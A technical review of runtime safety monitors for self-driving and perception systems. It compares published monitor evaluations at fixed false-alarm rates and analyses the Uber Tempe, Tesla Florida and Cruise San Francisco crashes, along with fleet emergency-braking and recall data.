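*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) compared four monitors on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the CARLA simulator. The two scenarios were a motorway where other vehicles cut in and a junction where they turned or crossed in front of the car. The monitors had to flag every frame in the last three seconds before a collision.

Two of the monitors use rules, one based on time to collision and the other on the distance formulas of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The third, SelfOracle, checks for novelty by flagging camera images that it reconstructs poorly. The researchers' own FusionMonitor is a small neural network that reads the messages between Apollo's modules, including the detected objects, their predicted paths and the car's plan.

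| Dangerous frames flagged | Motorway, 1% false alarms | Motorway, 5% | Junction, 1% | Junction, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0% | 23.1% | 1.6% | 21.6% |
| RSS | 10.8% | 31.8% | 10.3% | 26.9% |
| SelfOracle | 8.3% | 30.6% | 23.5% | 52.5% |
| FusionMonitor | 17.6% | 47.0% | 54.3% | 76.3% |

FusionMonitor ranked first in every comparison, but its lead over RSS on the motorway could be due to chance. Its 17.6 per cent there is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 9 points. Its lead at the junction is much clearer.

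The rules may have done badly on the motorway because safe and dangerous cut-ins involve similar positions and speeds until late in the manoeuvre. The researchers also had to adjust the rules' safety margins to reach the target false-alarm rate. An RSS monitor with margins chosen to flag 1 per cent of safe frames may be quite different from the one its designers intended.

The actual false-alarm rates were only roughly equal at the 5 per cent target, ranging from about 4.3 per cent for time to collision to 5.6 per cent for FusionMonitor at the junction, judging by the published precision and recall figures. That difference is too small to explain FusionMonitor's 24-point lead over SelfOracle. Cheng, Briand and Xie set the thresholds on safe runs but don't say whether those runs came from the training or the test set.

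### Counting crashes instead of frames

The motorway test contained only 25 crashes and the junction test 92. Each crash supplied about 59 dangerous frames, so the test sets contain less evidence than their thousands of frames suggest.

Counting by crash also changed the ranking. At the 5 per cent false-alarm rate, SelfOracle flagged at least one frame before 97.3 per cent of the motorway crashes, against 81.3 per cent for FusionMonitor. But a monitor that flagged frames at random would have done so before 95 per cent of them. When the researchers required ten flags in a row, SelfOracle's figure fell to 12.0 per cent and FusionMonitor's to 34.7 per cent. With three flags in a row at the 1 per cent rate, FusionMonitor led on the motorway by one crash, or four percentage points.

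SelfOracle's flags were apparently more scattered, which helps when one flag is enough but hurts when ten must occur together. Two monitors with the same false-alarm rate per frame can therefore interrupt very different numbers of trips. The paper doesn't give false-alarm rates per run, which an engineer would need to judge the per-crash figures.

FusionMonitor also warned earlier. When a warning required three flags in a row, at the 5 per cent false-alarm rate, its average warning came 2.3 seconds before the crash on the motorway and 2.5 seconds before it at the junction. SelfOracle's came at 1.1 and 1.7 seconds, and time to collision's at 1.2 and 1.3 seconds. A car approaching a stationary lorry at 50 km/h on a dry road needs about 1.5 seconds of warning. The monitors' averages leave out crashes without a warning. They also can't exceed three seconds, because the scoring counts any earlier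 flag as false, even if the car goes on to crash.

Cheng, Briand and Xie then used simulation to search for situations that FusionMonitor misjudged, and retrained it on them. They tested the retrained monitor on crashes that the original had missed. At the 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the share of dangerous frames flagged in those crashes rose from 25.3 to 39.8 per cent on the motorway and from 35.0 to 47.4 per cent at the junction. Some improvement was likely whatever they did, because they had chosen crashes that the original missed. Retraining on randomly chosen situations gave 28.5 and 41.1 per cent, so the search itself added about 11 percentage points on the motorway and 6 at the junction.

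### Thresholds chosen on the test routes

An engineer has to set a monitor's threshold before the car drives, but researchers can choose one afterwards that suits the test. In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) report results for thresholds set both ways. Their monitor reads a driving network's internal representations of other road users, the car itself and the road, and combines them into one risk score.

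The researchers tested the monitor on three driving networks in Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes. They used 132 routes for training, 44 for validation and 44 for the final test. Failures included collisions, running a red light or stop sign, and leaving the route. A warning counted if it came in the two seconds before a failure.

One alternative monitor, temporal consistency, raised an alarm when the car's recent plans and commands kept changing. Another, task-aware risk, estimated how well the current plan would work if the surrounding traffic were slightly different.

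| Driving network | Monitor | Failures with a warning, threshold from test routes | Failures with a warning, threshold from validation routes | False alarms with the validation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | SRP | 49.7% | 43.7% | 5.20% |
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 50.5% | 60.1% | 4.30% |
| UniAD | SRP | 72.5% | 76.5% | 5.65% |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 57.3% | 55.7% | 4.79% |
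| VAD | SRP | 71.3% | 81.2% | 5.77% |
| VAD | Temporal consistency | 72.3% | 69.8% | 4.35% |
| VAD | Task-aware risk | 73.9% | 20.6% | 3.29% |

Task-aware risk warned of more VAD failures than any other monitor when the researchers chose its threshold on the test routes. When they chose the threshold on the validation routes, it warned of the fewest, so an engineer who relied on the first result would have chosen the wrong monitor.

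On DriveTransformer, temporal consistency led SRP by less than one percentage point with thresholds from the test routes and by 16 points with thresholds from the validation routes. With the validation threshold, temporal consistency warned of more failures than with the test threshold, even though its false-alarm rate was lower (4.3 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent). This can't happen if both results come from the same runs, because raising a threshold can only remove alarms. The results may be averages over different runs, in which case the size of the 16-point lead is less certain than it looks.

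The researchers counted only the first failure on each of the 44 test routes, so each network had at most 44 failures. Random flags would also do well on this measure. If a monitor checked all 40 simulator steps in the two-second window and flagged 5 per cent of them at random, it would warn of 87 per cent of failures, more than any monitor in the table.

The per-frame results are better evidence that SRP detects danger. With thresholds set on validation data, SRP flagged 26, 45 and 64 per cent of dangerous frames on the three networks. This was about twice as many as temporal consistency flagged on the first network and more than twice as many on the other two. Flagging frames at random would have caught about 5 per cent.

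Liang and colleagues also applied the validation thresholds unchanged to 220 new Bench2Drive routes and 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark. SRP's false-alarm rate stayed between 2.7 and 6.4 per cent. SRP warned of 69 to 72 per cent of failures on the new Bench2Drive routes and 50 to 68 per cent on the other 20. These results are encouraging, although the driving networks and the simulator were the same as before. The 20 routes contained too few failures to compare the networks with any confidence.

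### Nine unsafe plans

A 5 per cent threshold drifted further in *Drive the Thoughts*, which tested monitors on Alpamayo 1.5. This Nvidia driving model writes a short explanation before it plans a path. For example, it might write "nudge left" because a bin is sticking out into the lane. In the newer monitors, a language model scores how well the path matches the explanation. Some versions gave the language model only the path, and others added the car's position in its lane.

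| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged, of 9 | False alarms on 91 safe plans |
|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, variational version | 0 | 3 |
| Fixed rules matching words to movements | 2 | 20 |
| SelfOracle, simpler version | 3 | 16 |
| Two-second following distance | 4 | 33 |
| Judge with the path | 5–6 | 28–44 |
| Judge with the path and lane position | 7 | 18–38 |

The researchers set SelfOracle's threshold to flag 5 per cent of normal recorded driving. On the safe test plans, one version flagged 18 per cent and the other 3 per cent. The simulator rebuilds scenes from real recordings, and its images contain visual flaws when the car leaves the recorded path. SelfOracle may have reacted to those flaws.

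The false-alarm rates in this study differ too much to rank the monitors directly, but two pairs are close. The best judge flagged seven unsafe plans with 18 false alarms, while the simpler SelfOracle flagged three with 16. Another judge flagged seven with 32, while the following-distance monitor flagged four with 33. The judge detected more unsafe plans in both pairs, but with only nine unsafe plans in total, the detection rates are uncertain. The 95 per cent Wilson interval is 45 to 94 per cent for seven detections and 12 to 65 per cent for three.

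On a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, the judges flagged seven to ten, while the SelfOracle and following-distance monitors flagged one to four. The set contained no safe plans, so it can't be used to measure false-alarm rates.

The researchers also left out 50 of the original 150 plans, including eight of the 17 unsafe ones, because people rated the written explanations unreliable. On the road, something would have to identify unreliable explanations before the judge could be useful. Two of the nine remaining unsafe plans matched their explanations, so even a perfect consistency check would have missed them.

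Most of the judges were also slow. One took a median of 3.75 seconds per plan, and another took 30 seconds. The only one that came close to ten judgements a second returned probabilities without writing text, and it raised 38 false alarms when it had the lane position.

### When the false-alarm rates differ

Engineers can rank two monitors with different false-alarm rates if one both misses fewer hazards and raises fewer false alarms. In an example from aviation, Dario and colleagues tested a network that finds the runway during landing. It made an error on about 20 per cent of the 2,212 simulated images they used.

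One input monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were normal for an approach. A second compared the image's brightness, saturation and other properties with those of the training images. A third monitor checked the network's internal values. In the table, residual hazard is the share of all images that had an error and that the monitors let through. Availability cost is the share of all images that had a correct result but that the monitors rejected. The last two columns give detection and false-alarm rates calculated from the published figures.

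| Monitors | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.202 | 0 | – | – |
| Position | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Image | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Network | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| Position and image | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% |
| Position and network | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% |
| All three | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

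Together, the two input monitors cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.127 by rejecting 35 per cent of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have cut it almost as much, to 0.131. The position and network monitors achieved the same reduction as the input monitors with fewer false alarms, so they are the better pair however heavily a miss is weighted against a false alarm.

The image monitor did much better on images that the researchers had deliberately damaged. It caught every error under the strongest noise, but only because it rejected every image. The network monitor caught 6 per cent of those errors. The position monitor could not detect the damage, which did not change the aircraft's recorded position. On images with a moderate frosted-glass blur, the image and network monitors each caught about 16 per cent of errors, and together they caught only 29 per cent. The best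 monitor therefore depends on the mix of errors in the test.

Combining monitors also raises the false-alarm rate. *ReAP* (2026) describes a robot monitor with one part that recognises failures and another that predicts them. The researchers set the two thresholds separately on successful runs, and either part can raise the alarm. If each part had a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the combined rate could be as high as 10 per cent. A fair comparison would have to fix the false-alarm rate of the whole monitor.

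### Finding the photographs with missed people

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor for a detector that sometimes misses people in photographs. The monitor compares the detector's internal signals with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network, and rejects a photograph when the difference exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold to reject 5 per cent of the validation photographs in which the detector had found everyone, and then kept it fixed.

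On ordinary test photographs, the detector found 64.3 per cent of people on its own and 84.5 per cent in the photographs that the new monitor accepted. With three monitors that used the detector's signals to look for unusual inputs, it found only about 65 per cent, which supports the view that novelty is a poor guide to error. The new monitor had the advantage of learning from labelled examples of missed people, but with a simpler monitor trained on the same labels, the detector found 69.1 per cent, so the labels alone don't explain the result.

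The improvement was much smaller on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches, paintings and scenes in bad weather. The average rose from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent, and the figure for bad weather rose from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. Zimmermann and colleagues' results for unfamiliar images contradict their conclusion that the detector found 85 per cent of people in both familiar and unfamiliar ones.

These percentages also count only the people in accepted photographs. A monitor could raise its percentage by rejecting crowded scenes, where the detector is more likely to overlook someone. A car on a crowded street would still have to respond to the scene, so its safety would depend on what the fallback did when the monitor rejected an image. The tests used still photographs and gave no warning times.

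### What a ranking does not explain

A fixed-rate comparison can show which monitor misses fewer hazards, but little about why. Comparing two thresholds helps slightly. At the junction in *EvoEye*, FusionMonitor flagged 54.3 per cent of dangerous frames at the 1 per cent false-alarm rate and 76.3 per cent at the 5 per cent rate. The stricter threshold therefore accounts for 22 percentage points of the misses. The remaining 23.7 per cent of dangerous frames scored too low even for the looser threshold. Their signals may have contained no sign of danger, or the monitor may have failed to recognise a sign that was there.

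Researchers can also retrain a monitor without one of its inputs. When Liang and colleagues removed DriveTransformer's representation of the car itself from their monitor's inputs, the share of failures that the monitor warned about fell from 49.7 to 31.0 per cent. That input was clearly useful, but the drop doesn't explain why the full monitor missed the other failures.

A monitor's assumptions can cause it to miss hazards. Some of the monitors in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* considered every movement that their equations of motion allowed an overlooked car to make, yet they still missed some dangerous plans. The researchers traced these misses to the equations, which restricted the cars' movements more than the equations used to label the plans, so the monitors underestimated where a car could go.

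Monitors can also get the same score for different reasons. When animals crossed the road in *AutoAgent0*, three of the alternative safety systems did not prevent collisions. The RSS monitor requested braking but was overridden, as described earlier. The uncertainty monitor never raised an alarm. The third system, which plans a path around obstacles, was not treating the animals as obstacles at the moment the researchers examined. A ranking by collisions would rate all three equally, although each needs a different repair.

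## Crash investigations and fleet records from public roads

A crash on a public road can't be rerun like a simulated episode, so investigators reconstruct it from logs, video and interviews, and can often establish why nothing stopped the vehicle. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) did this for a Tesla that hit a lorry in 2016 and for an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The most detailed account of a third crash, in San Francisco in 2023, comes from investigators hired by the robotaxi operator, Cruise.

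### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo SUV was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with one Uber employee in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 63 km/h, and she died. The times and speeds below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

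| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's label for her | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary |
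| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian when she was about 107 metres away and tracked her until the impact. The error arose in the next stage, where the software predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions. Whenever the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It then had no velocity for her, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When she was labelled a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up a history, it predicted that she would follow her lane, so in both cases it failed to predict that she would walk in front of the car.

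Labelling her a pedestrian might not have been enough, because the software did not treat crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could have inferred from her movement that she was crossing, but only if it had labelled her a pedestrian continuously.

For the car to stop in time, the software had to recognise her at least 2.1 seconds or so before impact. Uber had capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to develop and a stop from 72 km/h needed about 42 metres. This left the software about 3.5 seconds to recognise her after first detecting her. At the end of that time, it was predicting that she would travel along the next lane.

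### The one-second wait

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but by design the car did not brake hard for the next second. Uber called this "action suppression". It applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking beyond the normal limits, and it gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. Uber told investigators it added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

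After the delay, the car braked to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, so it braked less when the software recognised a hazard too late to avoid it. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the one-second delay would not have prevented the collision. If the car had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact within its existing limits, it would still have hit her at about 50 to 55 km/h, because the braking force built up so slowly. With the limit of 20 m/s³ on that build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h. Preventing the collision by braking alone would have required the system to recognise her earlier.

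The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining the delay with not braking when braking could reduce the severity of a crash but not prevent it. Uber later removed both features and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 40 km/h, so this is weak evidence about faster roads.

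Uber also changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation shows that the engineers had repaired this chain of errors, but because they knew exactly which crash the software had to handle, it can't show how the software would do in a different one.

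### The brakes Uber switched off

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake unit had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Both problems turned out to be solvable, and after the crash Uber kept Volvo's system active.

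Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash, varying the woman's walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 versions, the car slowed enough to give her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

These results are encouraging, but the simulation made the task easier by assuming perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 69 km/h when the simulated braking began, and Volvo had designed the pedestrian function only for speeds up to that limit. Closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided some independent support, as the same model of Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting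 it. The result of 17 out of 20 does not mean 85 per cent coverage, because all 20 runs are versions of one event.

### The operator as monitor

Uber's design left emergencies to the operator, who was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. In-car video showed that she spent 34 per cent of the time while the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records showed that her account was streaming a television programme. She looked down six seconds before the impact, looked up again with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit.

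If a hazard had arisen at a random moment in that trip, there was about a one-in-three chance that she would have been looking down. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put a second person in each car. If two people each looked away a third of the time, independently, both would be looking away a ninth of the time. The real benefit was probably smaller, because the second person spent part of the trip recording events on a laptop and both could have grown complacent for the same reason.

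The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In the dashboard video, the pedestrian becomes visible only two seconds before impact, and a driver with a reaction time of one second would have needed about 2.1 seconds to stop with the hardest braking the road allowed. But investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much further than the video suggested. A police officer driving the same SUV could see a colleague in dark clothing from 194 metres away. Although the officer was driving at walking pace and knew where to look, that distance leaves a large margin for stopping.

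Uber had cameras pointed at its operators and could have discovered the problem earlier, but it seldom reviewed the recordings unless someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. More operators may have broken the policy, because supervisors did not watch all the recordings.

### Florida, 2016: a lorry crossing the road

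On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling along a divided highway near Williston, Florida, using Autopilot, which controlled its speed and steering. A lorry coming the other way turned left across its path. The car passed under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and the driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gives these times:

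| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6.2 minutes | The driver turns on automatic steering |
| 1 minute 51 seconds | He sets the cruising speed to 119 km/h, his last recorded action |
| 1 minute 35 seconds | From this point the car detects no vehicle ahead |
| Up to 10.4 seconds | The two drivers have a clear view of each other |
| 0 | The car hits the trailer at 119 km/h without braking |

With a half-second delay and a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car at that speed needs about 95 metres to stop, so an alarm had to sound at least 2.9 seconds before impact. The forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking were both on, but neither activated.

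The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explained in its *ODI Resume* (2017) why a Tesla did not brake automatically for a trailer. The car braked automatically only if its camera and radar both identified something to brake for. The camera's software had learned to recognise vehicles from images of their rear ends, so the side of the trailer did not match what it had learned. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, but the trailer was moving across its path. NHTSA added that Tesla and its competitors designed this kind of object-recognition software to avoid unnecessary braking.

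Requiring two sensors to agree effectively reduces false alarms. If each sensor raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe situations, and their errors are independent, both will do so in only 0.01 per cent. But requiring agreement also increases misses. Two sensors that each detect 95 per cent of hazards will both detect only about 90 per cent. If one sensor hardly ever recognises a particular hazard, the system will rarely brake for it, even if the other sensor detects it every time.

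Tesla's explanations also involved false alarms. According to *Tesla looking at cameras, radar in Florida crash* (2016), a news report citing an unnamed source, the company gave US Senate staff two theories. Either the camera and radar both failed to detect the lorry, or the camera missed it and the software dismissed the radar signal as a false one, perhaps from an overpass or a sign. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had already suggested the second explanation in a tweet he later removed, writing that the radar "tunes out" objects such as overhead road signs to prevent needless stops (The Jakarta Post, 2016).

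The crash data do not show which theory was right. The NTSB found no record that the car had identified the lorry, but this could be because the radar received no usable signal (a sensor failure) or because the software rejected the signal (a filter suppressing an alarm). In both cases the monitor's design did not cover the hazard. None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed its emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic. In track tests after the crash, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path.

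NHTSA therefore closed its investigation without identifying a defect. The driver had died even though the system performed as designed, and a standard for faulty components does not cover such cases. Earlier government-sponsored research had tested emergency braking in crossing collisions and found it unreliable. The researchers doubted that emergency braking for these collisions would be available soon, partly because making the brakes respond to crossing vehicles could also increase false activations.

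Tesla announced a change to its radar software in September 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that the new version would follow objects over time and use a list of harmless signs and bridges built from the fleet's records. At first the cars would only collect data. Tesla said that radar alone would not trigger braking until false braking had been shown to be rare, so its fix for a missed detection depended on a low false-alarm rate.

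### Checking whether the driver is watching

Tesla expected the driver to act as the monitor, and the car checked the driver's attention by measuring force on the steering wheel. That force is easy to detect but a poor measure of attention, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message, or watch the road carefully with both hands in their lap.

Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds of that time. It displayed seven warnings and followed six of them with a chime. He touched the wheel after each warning, and the car let him continue. The NTSB criticised this design because it allowed him to disengage from driving for long periods.

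After the crash, Tesla shortened the warning intervals and disabled automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. On a road like this one, with no vehicle ahead, the first warning now came after two minutes. The driver had adjusted the cruising speed 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. If that action reset the timer, the new version would have given no warning between the adjustment and the collision with the lorry. The lockout might still have helped by ending his use of Autopilot earlier in the trip.

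### San Francisco, 2023: a fallback that caused a second injury

On 2 October 2023 an empty Cruise robotaxi was crossing a junction in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian had entered the far crosswalk against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's lane.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise filed the law firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two firms' timelines. Times are relative to the robotaxi's first contact with the pedestrian.

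| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi is travelling at 9 km/h and speeding up |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; its speed is 22 km/h |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
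| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering at 31 km/h |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

Cruise described the first impact as unavoidable. Koopman disagrees, citing Exponent's finding that braking at the moment the pedestrian entered the car's lane would have prevented contact. At 30 km/h and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car needed 4.8 of the available 6.6 metres to stop, which left about 0.2 seconds for the software and brakes to respond. The software took more than half a second to issue the braking command. No human driver could have reacted in 0.2 seconds, but a driver might have slowed earlier, on seeing a pedestrian stranded in the next lane with another car heading for her.

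The robotaxi had the information to do the same. When it was 4.8 seconds from hitting the pedestrian, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software was not designed to consider collisions between other road users.

The dragging had a different cause. According to Cruise, the software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from recognizing this. After standing still for about a twentieth of a second, the car set off to find a safer place to stop.

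Pulling over is a sensible fallback after many collisions because it clears the road. In this crash, it was safe only if nobody was under the car, which the software did not check. A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them.

Remote staff in Arizona could not intervene either. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. They could see and hear that something was badly wrong, but the car had started moving without their approval. Koopman argues that the car should have needed human permission to move after losing track of a pedestrian it had probably struck.

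A check designed for another purpose eventually stopped the robotaxi. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel spin, and the software stopped the car because it had lost traction, without detecting a person. The car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

Counting by episode would record one crash with a late alarm. It would leave out the second hazard, which the fallback created and which involved a separate monitor failure. To learn from such a crash, investigators need to record the two hazards separately.

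Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. NHTSA's recall record lists the share with the defect as 100 per cent, which means that every vehicle had the faulty software, not that the software misclassified every collision or even most of them.

The investigation also had limits that NTSB investigations do not have. Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, were clients of the law firm, Quinn Emanuel, which did not review the safety of the vehicles. The public version of Exponent's analysis is redacted. Sensor data supports the sequence of events well, but readers have to take more on trust about why Cruise designed the software as it did.

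### Why three chains of causes do not give a rate

Case reports are the best evidence that the causes engineers list separately also combine on real roads. In the Tempe crash, the software recognised the hazard late, a filter delayed the response, Uber had disabled a second monitor, and the human monitor was looking away. A simulated test that varied one of these factors at a time might never have produced that combination.

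Simulations of the Tempe crash are much more useful for identifying what could have prevented it than for dividing up the blame. In the simulations, Volvo's brakes would usually have prevented the crash, and so would Uber's revised software. An attentive operator probably would have too. The absence of any one of these could be called the cause of the whole accident, so it makes no sense to attribute, say, 40 per cent of it to one of them.

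Counting official crash findings can be misleading. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause in Tempe and listed Uber's safety management among the contributing factors. In Florida it named the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention. A researcher who sorted crashes by probable cause would put both under human error and find no monitor failures. The NTSB words its findings to support recommendations and does not intend them as a classification of missed detections.

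Calculating a rate also requires counting the hazards that did not end in a crash. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks while the software was driving. The software may have predicted the pedestrian's path correctly in some of those encounters, while in others the operator may have braked or the pedestrian may have waited. Without a count of each, nobody can say whether the Tempe error was the first with serious consequences in ten such encounters or in 1,000.

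Even the rate of fatal crashes is hard to estimate from one event. Uber's fleet had driven the 18-kilometre route about 50,000 times, or roughly 900,000 kilometres in total. One fatal crash in that distance is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate between one in 160,000 kilometres and one in 36 million. The evidence is weaker than this calculation implies, because the software changed over time and people look up the mileage of a route only after something has happened there.

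In March 2019, another Tesla drove under a semitrailer and lost its roof, in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* confirms that the driver was using partial automation. The second crash shows that the kind of crash seen in 2016 could recur, but two crashes are not enough to establish how many crossing lorries these cars met, or how often the driver or the car braked in time.

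Investigators also depend on manufacturers for data. The Tesla in the 2016 crash had no standard event recorder, and the NTSB needed Tesla's software to read the car's logs. The safety issues the agency raised included the lack of exposure data for automated vehicles, meaning records of how far and in what conditions people use the automation.

### Emergency braking across a whole fleet

Automatic emergency braking is the most widely deployed monitor of this kind, although it is mostly used with human drivers. Typically, the car warns the driver of a likely collision, adds force if the driver brakes too gently, and brakes by itself if the driver does nothing. In 2016, twenty manufacturers with 99 per cent of the US new-car market promised to fit it to nearly all light vehicles by September 2022.

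NHTSA quotes the forecast behind that agreement, which was that such systems would reduce rear-end crashes by 40 per cent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, expected the agreement to prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025. These predictions date from 2016 and cover only rear-end crashes, the type for which the technology was designed.

Unlike case reports, fleet statistics let researchers compare cars that have the system with similar cars that don't, so they can estimate how many crashes the brakes prevented without identifying each one. If cars without the system have 1,000 rear-end crashes and otherwise identical cars with it have 600 over the same distance, the system has prevented about 400. This is an estimate of coverage, although buyers who choose a car with the system may also drive more carefully.

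The comparison can also reveal harmful false alarms if researchers include insurers' records of crashes in which the equipped car was struck. Rear-end collisions caused by unneeded braking appear in those records, so a study that counts only crashes in which the equipped car struck something would miss them.

According to Uber's records, its test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Some of the test cars may have braked unnecessarily, while others may have been waiting at a red light. The totals do not distinguish between these cases, and ordinary cars are often hit from behind too, so such crashes need a closer look.

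Terrosi and colleagues found that a monitor's coverage depends on the controller, so engineers can't simply apply a figure for human drivers to a learned controller. People often hit the car ahead because they are distracted, and emergency braking works well against that mistake. A learned controller that already keeps its distance will rarely hit the car ahead, so its remaining hazards may be mostly crossing vehicles, unusual obstacles and misread road layouts.

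Regulators have to test for both missed hazards and false activations. In 2024, NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which required automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. As adopted, the standard included two tests for false activation, in which the car must drive over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars without braking sharply. The steel plate test addresses a known weakness of radar, which may register even the bottom of a drinks can as a large object, as Fortune noted.

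Such tests can catch a system that brakes at obvious false targets, but they can't establish how often a car brakes unnecessarily. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one event in 2 million kilometres, the limit in the earlier example based on ISO 21448, engineers would need about 6 million kilometres of driving without any unnecessary braking. Only a fleet could cover that distance in a reasonable time, and someone would still have to decide which braking events were unnecessary.

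### Waymo's recalls and the missing denominator

Robotaxi fleets now drive far enough to produce statistics, but the published records are mostly about failures. In June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after several incidents in which its cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

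The 4,000 is the number of vehicles recalled, not the number of errors. To calculate an incident rate, an analyst would need to know how many closed ramps the cars had encountered.

Nor does a recall of this kind reveal whether a separate monitor was present. The incidents are compatible with at least three explanations:

- The driving software had no independent monitor for road closures.
- There was a monitor, but its rule covered collisions and not closures. An empty ramp contains nothing to hit, so the monitor would have correctly stayed silent.
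- A monitor raised an alarm, and the car continued because the alarm came late or other software overruled it.

Engineers would have to add a monitor in the first case, extend the monitor's rule in the second, and change its timing or authority in the third.

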